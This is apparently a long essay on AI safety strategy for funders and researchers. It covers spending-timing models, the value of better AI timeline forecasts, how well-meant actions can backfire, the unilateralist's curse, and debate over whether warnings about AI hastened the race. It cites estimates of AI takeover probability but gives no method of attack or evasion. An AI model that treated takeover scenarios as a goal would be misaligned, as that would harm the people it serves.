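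The same essay cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort. Greenblatt's estimate under a strong international agreement with a slowdown was 7%, later revised to 19%. Part of that reduction comes from giving technical researchers time to get their work applied, so the figures don't show what action would achieve in place of research.

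In the comments, one reader doubted that current best practices would be enough. The author replied that the claim covers present and near-term systems, and that companies would find out by using the practices whether they were enough. Another reader worried that AI systems that keep learning after release could make many current tests obsolete.

Under the fourth premise, the downsides of acting include the harm a badly chosen measure can do and whatever else the same people could have achieved. Here the CeSIA essay relies on Green-Lowe's count of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 to one. Its author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher, and discloses an interest as the head of an organisation that does advocacy. The ratio suggests that advocacy is neglected, but it can't show what one more advocate would accomplish.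 It also covers only governance, and Green-Lowe, replying to a reader, had no complaint about technical safety research.

### If the strategy is wrong

Disagreements within the field make it hard to accept the claim in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of Green-Lowe's series, that the abstract research needed to build the field is largely complete. If it is, most of the remaining work is implementation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer encountered more opposition to standard views than expected, and found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. Two years later, *Which questions can't we punt* still reports more open strategy questions than researchers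 have time for.

The answers to some of these questions could reverse a recommendation. Even the CeSIA essay argues that funders should pay for research that might prove it wrong, and gives as an example the possibility that a takeover by humans would be worse than a takeover by AI. If that were true, a policy that kept AI under control by putting it in very few hands could be a mistake, even if its supporters carried it out well.

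Checking can still be worthwhile when the deadline is near. Like the funder who backs A while the study runs, the group with three years left can keep working while it learns. If a tenth of its people spend a year looking for a better direction, again with an even chance of success, the group gives up 6 points of work in the first year and expects to gain 20 in each of the next two. Its expected total rises from 180 to 214, as much as it would get by hiring almost a fifth more people and continuing as before.

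A 50% chance of success is optimistic for so small a team, but the plan is worthwhile as long as the chance is above 7.5% and everyone else changes direction when the team finds something better.

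## How fast should money be spent, and how much is a better forecast worth?

Researchers can't save this year's hours for later, but funders can invest their money and have more to spend in later years. Funders therefore have to decide how fast to spend as well as what to spend on. If they wait, they will also know more about what to fund, but the money may achieve nothing if transformative AI arrives before they spend it.

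In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders were spending 3% at most.

### How the model works

The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and holds stocks of money, research and influence. Research here covers technical safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, so it includes much of what others would call direct action. Influence is control over how developers build AGI, through personal contacts or policy.

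With Cook's own guesses for the main quantities, the stocks change each year like this:

Change in money = *rM* − *x* − *y*

Change in research = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

Change in influence = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

*M*, *R* and *I* are the three stocks, and *x* and *y* are the year's spending on research and influence. Unspent money grows at rate *r*, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending buys only 23% more research, so a funder who spreads a sum over two years gets about 62% more research than one who spends it all in a single year.

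Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, because the developers who listen to the funder may lose their lead to others. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, which the factor *c* represents. Cook guessed that a unit of influence would eventually cost 50 times what it did in 2015.

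Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness, *S*. The chance that AGI goes well depends on preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

*S*₀ is the level at which the chance is 50%, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. In the "medium" case, the chance would be 10% if AGI arrived immediately, and about 22 more units of preparedness would raise it to 50%. The same 22 units would raise the chance from 25% to 96% in the "easy" case, but only from 4% to 11% in the "hard" case.

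Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder maximises the average chance of success across all possible dates, weighted by how likely each date is. Success also counts for 2% less with each passing year, to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

### What the model gives

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best plan does than spending a constant 2% a year on research and 2% on influence.

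| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (1.6%) |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if transformative AI is near and slower spending if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, the first units of preparedness achieve little. A funder with decades therefore does better to let its money grow until it can buy enough preparedness to get through the steep part of the curve, where each unit achieves more, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long.

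The gains are relative, so a 39% gain on a 15% chance of success would raise it to about 21%. The gains are smaller, usually 5–15%, when the best plan is compared with spending only what the investments earn and keeping capital level. Although the best spending rates differ sevenfold, a funder who follows a sensible rule of thumb does not lose very much.

Research and influence each get about half the money in every scenario, but this split depends on guesses about diminishing returns. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges and drew values from them at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. A plan that could change once did best at about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook ran few samples, but for a funder who doesn't know which cell of the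 table it is in, these rates are a better guide than the 35%.

The model also leaves out research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. If others fund most of the research, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that the funder's spending can't delay AGI, so it can't be used to estimate the value of campaigning for a slowdown.

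### If an alarm announces AGI

Cook and Corlouer use the term "fire alarm" for an event that tells the funder exactly how far away AGI is. If the alarm comes six months before AGI and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, utility (the chance of success after the yearly discount) is 36% higher than with no alarm. If it comes a year before and the funder can spend 20%, utility is 56% higher. The best rate of spending before the alarm is also higher than it would be if no alarm were coming. Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should be able to recognise when AGI is close and have a plan ready for that period.

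The 36% and 56% are less reliable than the figures in the table because they depend on the model's unit of money. Research spending is raised to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the spending term by 63 before the alarm but only by 2 afterwards. The choice of unit therefore changes how much last-minute spending is worth, when it should make no difference. The table's figures assume no alarm, so this problem doesn't affect them.

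### What has changed since 2022

In October 2022, Cook estimated that donors in the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, and used $4 billion as the amount available for AI risk. More than half of the $32.3 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. A funder with less money should save for longer before trying to reach the steep part of the curve, so the amount available affects the best spending rate as well as the result. With a tenth of the money, the model's utility falls from 0.32 to 0.09.

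Spending has risen sharply since then. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A billion a year would be a quarter of Cook's $4 billion, which is high in the table's range. The comparison is rough because the amount available has changed and some commitments cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI.

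The table's dates also need to be shifted, because a 2030 median was eight years away in 2022 and the same distance from today would be 2034. Ord's current median of 2038 therefore falls between the first two columns, and the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts falls between the last two. No column corresponds to Hassabis's two to three years.

Staffing can also limit how fast a funder spends. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside the same organisation, explains that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A funder in that position has to recruit before it can spend faster.

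### Does money still matter after AGI?

An earlier model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021), gave much lower optimal spending rates, never above 5% a year. If the median date for AGI is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If the median is 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

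The difference seems to come mainly from assumptions about leftover money. Dickens assumed that if AGI turns out friendly, the funder benefits in proportion to the logarithm of whatever it has left, so each doubling of the remainder adds the same benefit. Spending on safety then makes a good outcome more likely but slightly less good. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. When an earlier draft of Dickens's model did the same, the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions to spend all of it at a single time.

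The models also differ in other assumptions that affect how fast to spend. Dickens's funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so it has no reason to spread out its spending. Cook and Corlouer's funder starts with capital that grows by 20% a year, and can spend that growth each year without getting poorer. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell.

A reader, William Kiely, objected to Dickens that a friendly AGI would bring a future of astronomical value however much money the funder had left, so the funder should maximise the chance of getting one. Dickens did not think this was obvious, but had no firm view of the world after AGI either. The model was meant to test whether shorter timelines call for faster spending even when money has other uses, and in the model they did. The 5% figure is more a result of that test than advice to funders.

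In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) has since worked out how fast to give away a personal charitable fund under a different assumption, that money stops mattering once AI transforms the world. A donor who knew this would happen in five years would give 20% a year, and one who knew it would take ten years would give 10%. A donor who thinks the two equally likely can split the fund between the two plans, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5%. If the possible dates are spread around a median of seven years, Dickens calculates that the donor should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after.

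That is four times the peak rate in 2021, though the median is only three years shorter. The later model isn't strictly comparable, since it ignores investment returns and assumes that spending evenly is best. A commenter, OscarD, argued that returns were too important to leave out, because AI funds might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are, if anything, weak evidence of lower future returns.

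*Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, makes a case for waiting that depends heavily on high investment returns. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most AI research. MacAskill and Davidson think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI workers would by then remove the hiring problem that slows organisations' growth. On this view, large donors should do most of their giving during the explosion rather than treat AGI as a deadline. The case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the argument might fail altogether if expanding philanthropy requires a sequence of real-world lessons that AI can't speed up.

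In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%. Its best argument is that other future donors own AI shares too. If a donor's billion dollars is half of all giving this year and everyone's investments then grow tenfold, the resulting $10 billion will be a very small part of total giving. Manifund also argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that by the time AI can replace their staff, humans may already have lost influence. Manifund makes grants with donors' money and suggests that someone give it $100 million, so it has an interest in early giving. Its argument about other donors still holds, provided that what a donor achieves depends on its share of total funding.

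### The value of knowing the date

The best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's table depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives, which suggests that a better forecast would be valuable. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to estimate this value. A funder is unsure whether to believe a short forecast, with a median of 2027, or a medium one, with a median of 2039. It makes the best plan for its current beliefs, then changes its mind and makes a new plan. The gain is how much better the new plan does than the old one, judged by the new beliefs.

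According to Cook's summary, a funder gains 40% by moving from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and 20% by moving the other way. But in the worked example, moving from medium to short timelines adds 20%, while moving from short to medium adds 35%, raising utility from 0.127 to 0.172. Cook also writes in the discussion that funders who are mistakenly confident in short timelines stand to gain the most. The summary may have the two directions reversed.

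*We need unhobbled donors* argues that, for existing donors, giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late, because organisations take years to build and money may have lost its use by 2028 or 2029. In Cook's worked example, spending too early is the worse mistake, because the funder gives up years of growth. But Cook's example has only one funder. If new donors will replace the money that an early giver has spent, giving too early does much less harm.

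Either way, these gains come from the funder changing its mind completely. Shifting its credence in short timelines by less than ten percentage points adds little or nothing, and even moving from 40% to 60% adds very little.

### Why an important question can be a poor research project

Research on the date of transformative AI is worth little even though the date could matter a lot, partly because a confident funder rarely learns anything that changes its mind, as in the monitoring example. If a funder is 95% sure of medium timelines, and learning that they are short would improve its plan by 20–40%, a study that settled the question would be worth only 1–2% on average, and real studies are worth less because they don't settle it.

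A small change in belief is also worth little to a funder who sets a spending rate, though for a different reason. Unlike the funder choosing between two monitors, this one can adjust after any piece of evidence, but a rate near the best one already does almost as well. The gain from adjusting grows roughly with the square of the change in belief, so if moving all the way from one forecast to the other is worth 40%, moving a tenth of the way is worth about 0.4%.

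Cook also noted in 2022 that the community was spending less than even medium timelines would justify, and so should spend faster whichever forecast was right. Coefficient Giving has since increased its spending, so that may no longer be true, and a better forecast could be worth more to funders now than it was then.

Forecasting research is most useful to people whose beliefs are likely to change a lot, and to those who have already committed heavily to one date. Cook also ran a version of the model for individuals and teams, who choose between building capacity, such as skills and trust, and "crunching", which means using up that capacity on immediate work. In this version, the gains from a change of mind were 18% and 45%. Someone who has given up training to work towards a 2027 deadline therefore has a strong reason to check the forecast. They lose less by being wrong if the urgent work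 teaches them the same skills, which Cook thinks it often does.

### Why researchers and funders may plan for different dates

A possible arrival date for transformative AI can deserve attention because it is likely or because people could achieve more if it turned out to be right. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill call the second reason leverage in Forethought's note on short timelines. For work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that a takeover would destroy.

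They estimate that this future is worth 30–50% more if AI automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. They calculate this by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that AI does not take over and that the conditions in the rows above have been met.

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
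| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| No failure to reflect or to bargain well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor is about four to five times as optimistic as MacAskill, but only the ratio between each person's estimates for the dates affects the choice, and their ratios are fairly close, at 1.29 and 1.54. They expect a sudden transition in 2027 to make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both rate 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they think authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by then. They also say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

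Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two percentage points if the date is 2027 but only one if it is 2035. On Taylor's figures, the researcher's leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for 2027 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 for 2035, so the researcher should plan for 2027 unless 2035 is more than about 1.5 times as likely. A funder whose money would cut risk by one point in 2027 and two in 2035 has leverage of 0.21 and 0.54, and should plan for 2035 unless 2027 is more than about 2.5 times as likely.

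Forethought expects real researchers and funders to differ in roughly this way. If the date is 2027, people who already know the field can start work today, but nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then, because it takes time to set up new organisations and train new researchers. A 2035 date would leave time for both. A slower transition might also let funders hire large numbers of human-controlled AI researchers. Researchers can't save their labour for that period directly. As Dickens pointed out in 2021, they can only turn it into money and later buy labour with that money, which may not work well if there are too few talented people to hire.

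Cook and Corlouer's funder would probably spend more slowly if it accepted Taylor and MacAskill's estimate for Forethought. Cook and Corlouer's yearly discount makes a success in 2035 worth about 15% less than one in 2027, whereas Taylor and MacAskill estimate that it is worth 29–54% more. Their estimate would be a reason to keep some money for the mid-2030s, but not for the 2040s, when they expect a success to be worth less again.

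## When does acting on an immature strategy make things worse?

In practice, an action meant to reduce a risk can *backfire* by increasing the risk or closing off a better option. The spending models leave out this possibility, since a badly timed grant achieves less than it might have but never makes AI more dangerous. The monitoring example leaves it out too, because backing the wrong programme achieved nothing but did no harm.

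Suppose a group can campaign for an AI testing law. The campaign has a 0.7 probability of helping, which gains 10 points. Otherwise it loses 20 points by provoking a backlash that keeps better laws off the agenda for years.

| Choice | Campaign would help (0.7) | Campaign would harm (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which, then choose | 10 | 0 | 7 |

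Campaigning without knowing whether it will help is worth 1 point on average, and campaigning only when it helps is worth 7, so knowing in advance is worth 6. All 6 points come from avoiding a 30% chance of losing 20. If failure did no harm, the group would campaign whatever a study found, and knowing in advance would be worth nothing. A study that is right only 80% of the time would still be worth 3.4 points.

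Possible harm can also make it worth waiting when the deadline is near. If the opportunity to act may end without warning, studying first yields 7*p* points, where *p* is again the chance that the study finishes in time. Before subtracting the cost of the study, this is better than the 1 point from campaigning immediately if *p* is above one in seven. For a three-year study and a mean deadline of two years, *p* is 0.22, so studying first yields about 1.6 points. In the monitoring example, with the same study length and deadline, studying first yielded 22, compared with 60 for acting immediately.

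A small error in the estimated chance of success could also overturn the case for campaigning blind. If the chance is really 0.65, the campaign has an expected payoff of −0.5. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises dropping any option that might do great harm and choosing among the rest, partly because such estimates are fragile. Here the group would give up an expected gain of only 1 point to avoid that risk. If the campaign were 95% likely to help, the group would give up 8.5 points.

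### Early choices that stick

In its early days, 80,000 Hours got some easy press coverage by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate the money. The staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident it was the best. Many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation, although 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people should do something else.

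Early choices are hard to reverse. Most people give a new group only a moment's attention, and journalists work from older articles. A published view attracts recruits who already agree with it. Managers find it hard to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, even one they know is wrong.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) describes growing large and adopting a political identity as choices that the effective altruism movement might struggle to undo, and recommends avoiding or delaying such choices when uncertainty is high. That advice conflicts with Ord's case for early recruitment, especially when a movement doesn't yet know what its recruits should do.

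Outsiders can also take over a movement. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that people who fear extinction from AI agree that something must be done but not on what, and that such movements tend to push poorly thought-out programmes and attract opportunists. In this account, campaigners with other concerns, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took over the name "AI safety", and the original group moved to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many of the people described are active, thought this history of the names was wrong.

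A weak rule can become entrenched in a similar way. Landau-Taylor reports that some people in the movement want laws requiring models to pass safety benchmarks, while others call this "safetywashing", because a pass would suggest that current techniques are good enough for superintelligence. If the critics are right, premature regulation could be worse than none, since legislators who think they have dealt with a problem rarely return to it soon.

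OpenAI's founders considered bylaws that would have required the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Sam Altman proposed them in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI has published. The rule had an obvious gap, since it would have left the company free to build such a technology. It also relied on the board's power over the company, and in 2023 the board tried to remove Altman as chief executive and failed.

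### Opposition and lost credibility

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, worries in *What if the timelines are correct?* about "regretful actions", policies that make sense only if powerful AI is close. One is security so strict that it makes AI companies' staff miserable. If the danger takes longer to arrive, the companies may tire of the rules and drop them, perhaps just before they need them. Another is requiring outside testing before every release. Clark, whose company would have to comply, sees the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, as a preview of the blowback this could cause, but he gives no evidence that the fight made later laws harder to pass.

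Even a correct idea can provoke lasting opposition. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that patients got far fewer infections when doctors washed their hands. According to 80,000 Hours, he communicated badly, quarrelled with colleagues and lost his position. The hospital gave up handwashing, and thousands of patients died of infections before later researchers proved him right. Some thought about how to persuade the other doctors might have helped, whereas more research on handwashing would not have helped much.

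Clark's third regretful action is to dramatise a particular misuse of AI to get politicians' attention. If the misuse doesn't happen, they may ignore the next warning. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that people who said AGI was imminent may have used up the credibility they will need when it arrives.

Marcus's argument depends partly on the claim that language models are weak, which looks less plausible now. In the forecasts that Todd scored, most people had expected too little progress. But a warning that names a date can be discredited even if the danger is real. Someone who insists that AGI will arrive by 2027 will look foolish in 2028 if it hasn't, even if it arrives in 2029. Someone who says there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2027 risks less credibility, but is also less likely to get news coverage.

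People may also act on a warning too literally. Landau-Taylor gives the example of *The Limits to Growth*, which presented its models of industrial collapse as illustrations. According to Landau-Taylor, enough of its followers took the models at face value to bring about China's one-child policy and coercive sterilisation in India. Those policies had other causes too, but ending them could not undo the harm to people who had been kept from having children.

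### The unilateralist's curse

Clark adds that a public demonstration of misuse might give somebody the idea. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. All four had chosen to keep it secret, but it took only one magazine to make it public. Staff at the *Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

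Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this kind of thing happens too often, even among people who all want the best for everyone. Suppose several people could each take the same action, and each estimates its value independently, with random errors that average zero. If each person acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated the action's value.

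In their model, an action has true value *V*, and each estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is:

Chance that somebody acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each person who could take it estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If people act whenever their estimate is positive, one person alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though each person's own chance of acting is still 16%.

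The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will block too many good actions. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

One remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can estimate the action's value assuming everyone else judged it harmful, since only then does their own decision make a difference. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. People can also agree to vote or to let one person decide. Even letting the tallest person decide removes most of the loss, because height is unrelated to optimism.

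In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might have done harm in the past, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Stanislav Petrov and Semmelweis, though 80,000 Hours uses Semmelweis as a lesson in getting along with colleagues. These examples are poor evidence, because people remember unilateral successes better than failures. Few remember Thomas Austin, for example, who started a rabbit plague in Australia by releasing a dozen or two in 1859.

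Commenters on the post made two better points. One was that the model applies only if everyone is trying to serve the common good. The commenter doubted this was true of the Pentagon Papers, the secret Vietnam War documents that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, because most of the people who chose not to leak them had been involved in what they revealed. The other point was that a group can encourage its members to think independently while acting together, which keeps the variety of opinion that makes a vote informative.

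The model also assumes that errors are independent. People who work on AI risk read the same essays and often know one another, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. That weakens both the curse and the remedy, because people who share a mistake will vote for it. When opinions differ, 80,000 Hours suggests abandoning a project if a significant minority of informed people think it would do serious harm. If they only think it won't achieve much, that is little reason to stop.

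### Did fear of AI help start the race?

The most disputed case of backfire in AI safety is the founding of the companies now racing to build AGI. Landau-Taylor argues that people who feared superintelligence brought it closer by persuading entrepreneurs that it was possible and would be immensely powerful.

Much of the evidence comes from the people involved. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about superintelligent AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. In a 2023 post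 quoted by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI and with being "critical in the decision to start openai".

Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He also testified that he was "a fool" to fund the company (The Decoder, *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*). His regret was about a charity turning into a hugely valuable business, not about starting a race.

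Neither man is a neutral witness. Musk was suing OpenAI, whose lawyers told the jury that he had lost a power struggle and resented the company's success. Altman's praise of Yudkowsky reads partly as a jab at a critic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* explains Musk's part more simply, as another cool-sounding thing he did on impulse and later regretted. Still, the 2015 email predates the quarrels and shows that the founders wanted to keep Google from developing advanced AI first.

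It is much harder to show that this made the world worse. The prospect of large profits from powerful AI might well have led someone to start a rival to DeepMind even if there had been no warnings, perhaps a little later and with people in charge who cared less about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build what they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. People still disagree about whether that reduced the danger or added another competitor. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, one participant expected work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if timelines turned out to be long. Another replied that Anthropic and others had used short timelines to justify pushing AI forward.

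The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, after realising that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which led to Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Like Altman, Rotblat acted on a guess about what a rival would do.

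Some of the harm in the AI case was foreseeable. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 why raising awareness wouldn't simply inspire people to build the technology faster. Both accepted that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. If that is a fair account, they passed up a few weeks of research that might have changed whom they tried to persuade.

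Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince the United States that AI is the key to the future, it will fund military AI, and a badly designed pause would only move researchers from companies to the armed forces. On LessWrong, readers of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that most AI policy organisations don't seek a pause, but want things like transparency and more safety research, which could be useful however fast AI develops. One reader added that government interest might help safety more than capabilities, because safety spending was about $0.1 billion a year against $200 billion for capabilities and so had far more room to grow. However, a government might not spend the money on safety.

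### The costs of holding back

Doing nothing scored zero in the campaign example, which is too high. If the danger grows while the group does nothing, the score might be −5. Campaigning without knowing whether it would help then beats doing nothing by 6 points instead of 1, and the value of knowing falls from 6 points to 4.5.

A common argument for waiting is that a group can always take an irreversible action later, so it should keep the option open. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes this reasoning and warns against using it too simply. With a deadline, the group may not be able to act later, so the argument's main premise may be false. 80,000 Hours also expects the people who least need its calls for caution to take them most to heart.

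Starting with a small trial can avoid much of the dilemma. Suppose the group first campaigns in one state, at a tenth of the full scale, and uses the result to decide whether to continue. If the campaign works, the group completes it and gains 10 in all. If it fails, the group loses 2 instead of 20. The expected payoff is 6.4, almost as high as if the group knew in advance whether the campaign would work. This approach works only if there is time for a second stage and the harm stays in proportion to the size of the trial. A small campaign can still provoke a national backlash, and some actions, such as publishing a bomb design, can't be tried on a small scale or undone.

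Research can backfire too. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for results that could be misused. 80,000 Hours says that by announcing it would study careers, it delayed others in the effective altruism community from starting similar projects. It also warns that many mediocre papers can put talented students off a young field. A group that chooses research because it seems harmless should check who could use the results, and whether someone else would have done the work better.

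### Which actions are least exposed

Clark lists some "no regret" actions that should help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040: outside testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, stronger security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and power stations. The first two mainly help people see what is happening, so they are hard to regret. The last is a strange choice for anyone who fears that AI is moving too fast, since more chips and electricity would speed it up. Even if an action's value doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives, it can still depend on a disputed view of what the danger is.

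Landau-Taylor would put the effort into making governments, universities and companies more competent in general, which would be useful even if AGI never came. Ord made a similar point in 2014 about money and political influence, which people can redirect when they learn more. Neither approach is entirely safe, because competent institutions take a long time to build and, as Landau-Taylor's account of the history of AI safety shows, others can use a movement's money and talent for their own ends.

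None of these lists is enough if powerful AI is very near. Clark thought the no-regret actions would almost certainly fall short if it arrived in 2026 or 2027. People would then have to consider riskier measures in AI policy, which 80,000 Hours thinks may already be the riskiest field it recommends. The field has no settled reputation, its successes are hard to measure, and people working in it have to coordinate groups with conflicting interests.

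People usually reduce the risk of making things worse by gaining experience first. 80,000 Hours generally advises working in an area for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, and longer in complicated fields. On Hassabis's forecast, that could take all the time left. The guide allows exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train first. Newcomers who can't wait can still join an established organisation, where someone more experienced can stop a bad idea before it leaves the organisation.

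## Which research is still worth paying for when time is short?

Even when time is short, a study with a small chance of improving a decision can be worth more than it costs if the decision is important enough, although most such studies will finish too late or change nothing. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, but they still advise funders to pay for research that reduces uncertainty about real decisions.

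Whether a particular study qualifies depends on a short multiplication:

Value of the study = money it could redirect × chance it is in time × chance it changes the plan × improvement if the plan changes

The study is worth buying if the result is more than it costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is about to spend $50 million on AI safety and could first commission a $100,000 study to inform the plan. The study has a 5% chance of changing the plan, and the new plan would do 20% more good. That improvement would be worth as much as another $10 million spent on the old plan, so a 5% chance of it is worth $500,000.

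| Chance of finishing in time | Value of the study | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |

With the exponential deadlines used earlier, a three-year study has a 20% chance of finishing in time if the average deadline is a little under two years away. A six-month study with the same deadline has a 76% chance and is worth about $380,000.

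The study is a good buy because the plan is large. It costs 0.2% of the plan, so the three percentages need to multiply to only 0.2% for the study to be worth its cost. If the same study could redirect only $1 million, it would be worth at most $10,000. The comparison doesn't depend on how much is at stake if AI goes badly. If AI risk matters twice as much as the funder thought, the study would do twice as much good, but so would spending the $100,000 on the plan.

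The example also assumes that the study doesn't delay spending the $50 million. A delay that made the plan 1% less valuable would cost $500,000, which is the most the study could be worth.

### Numbers that are easy to exaggerate

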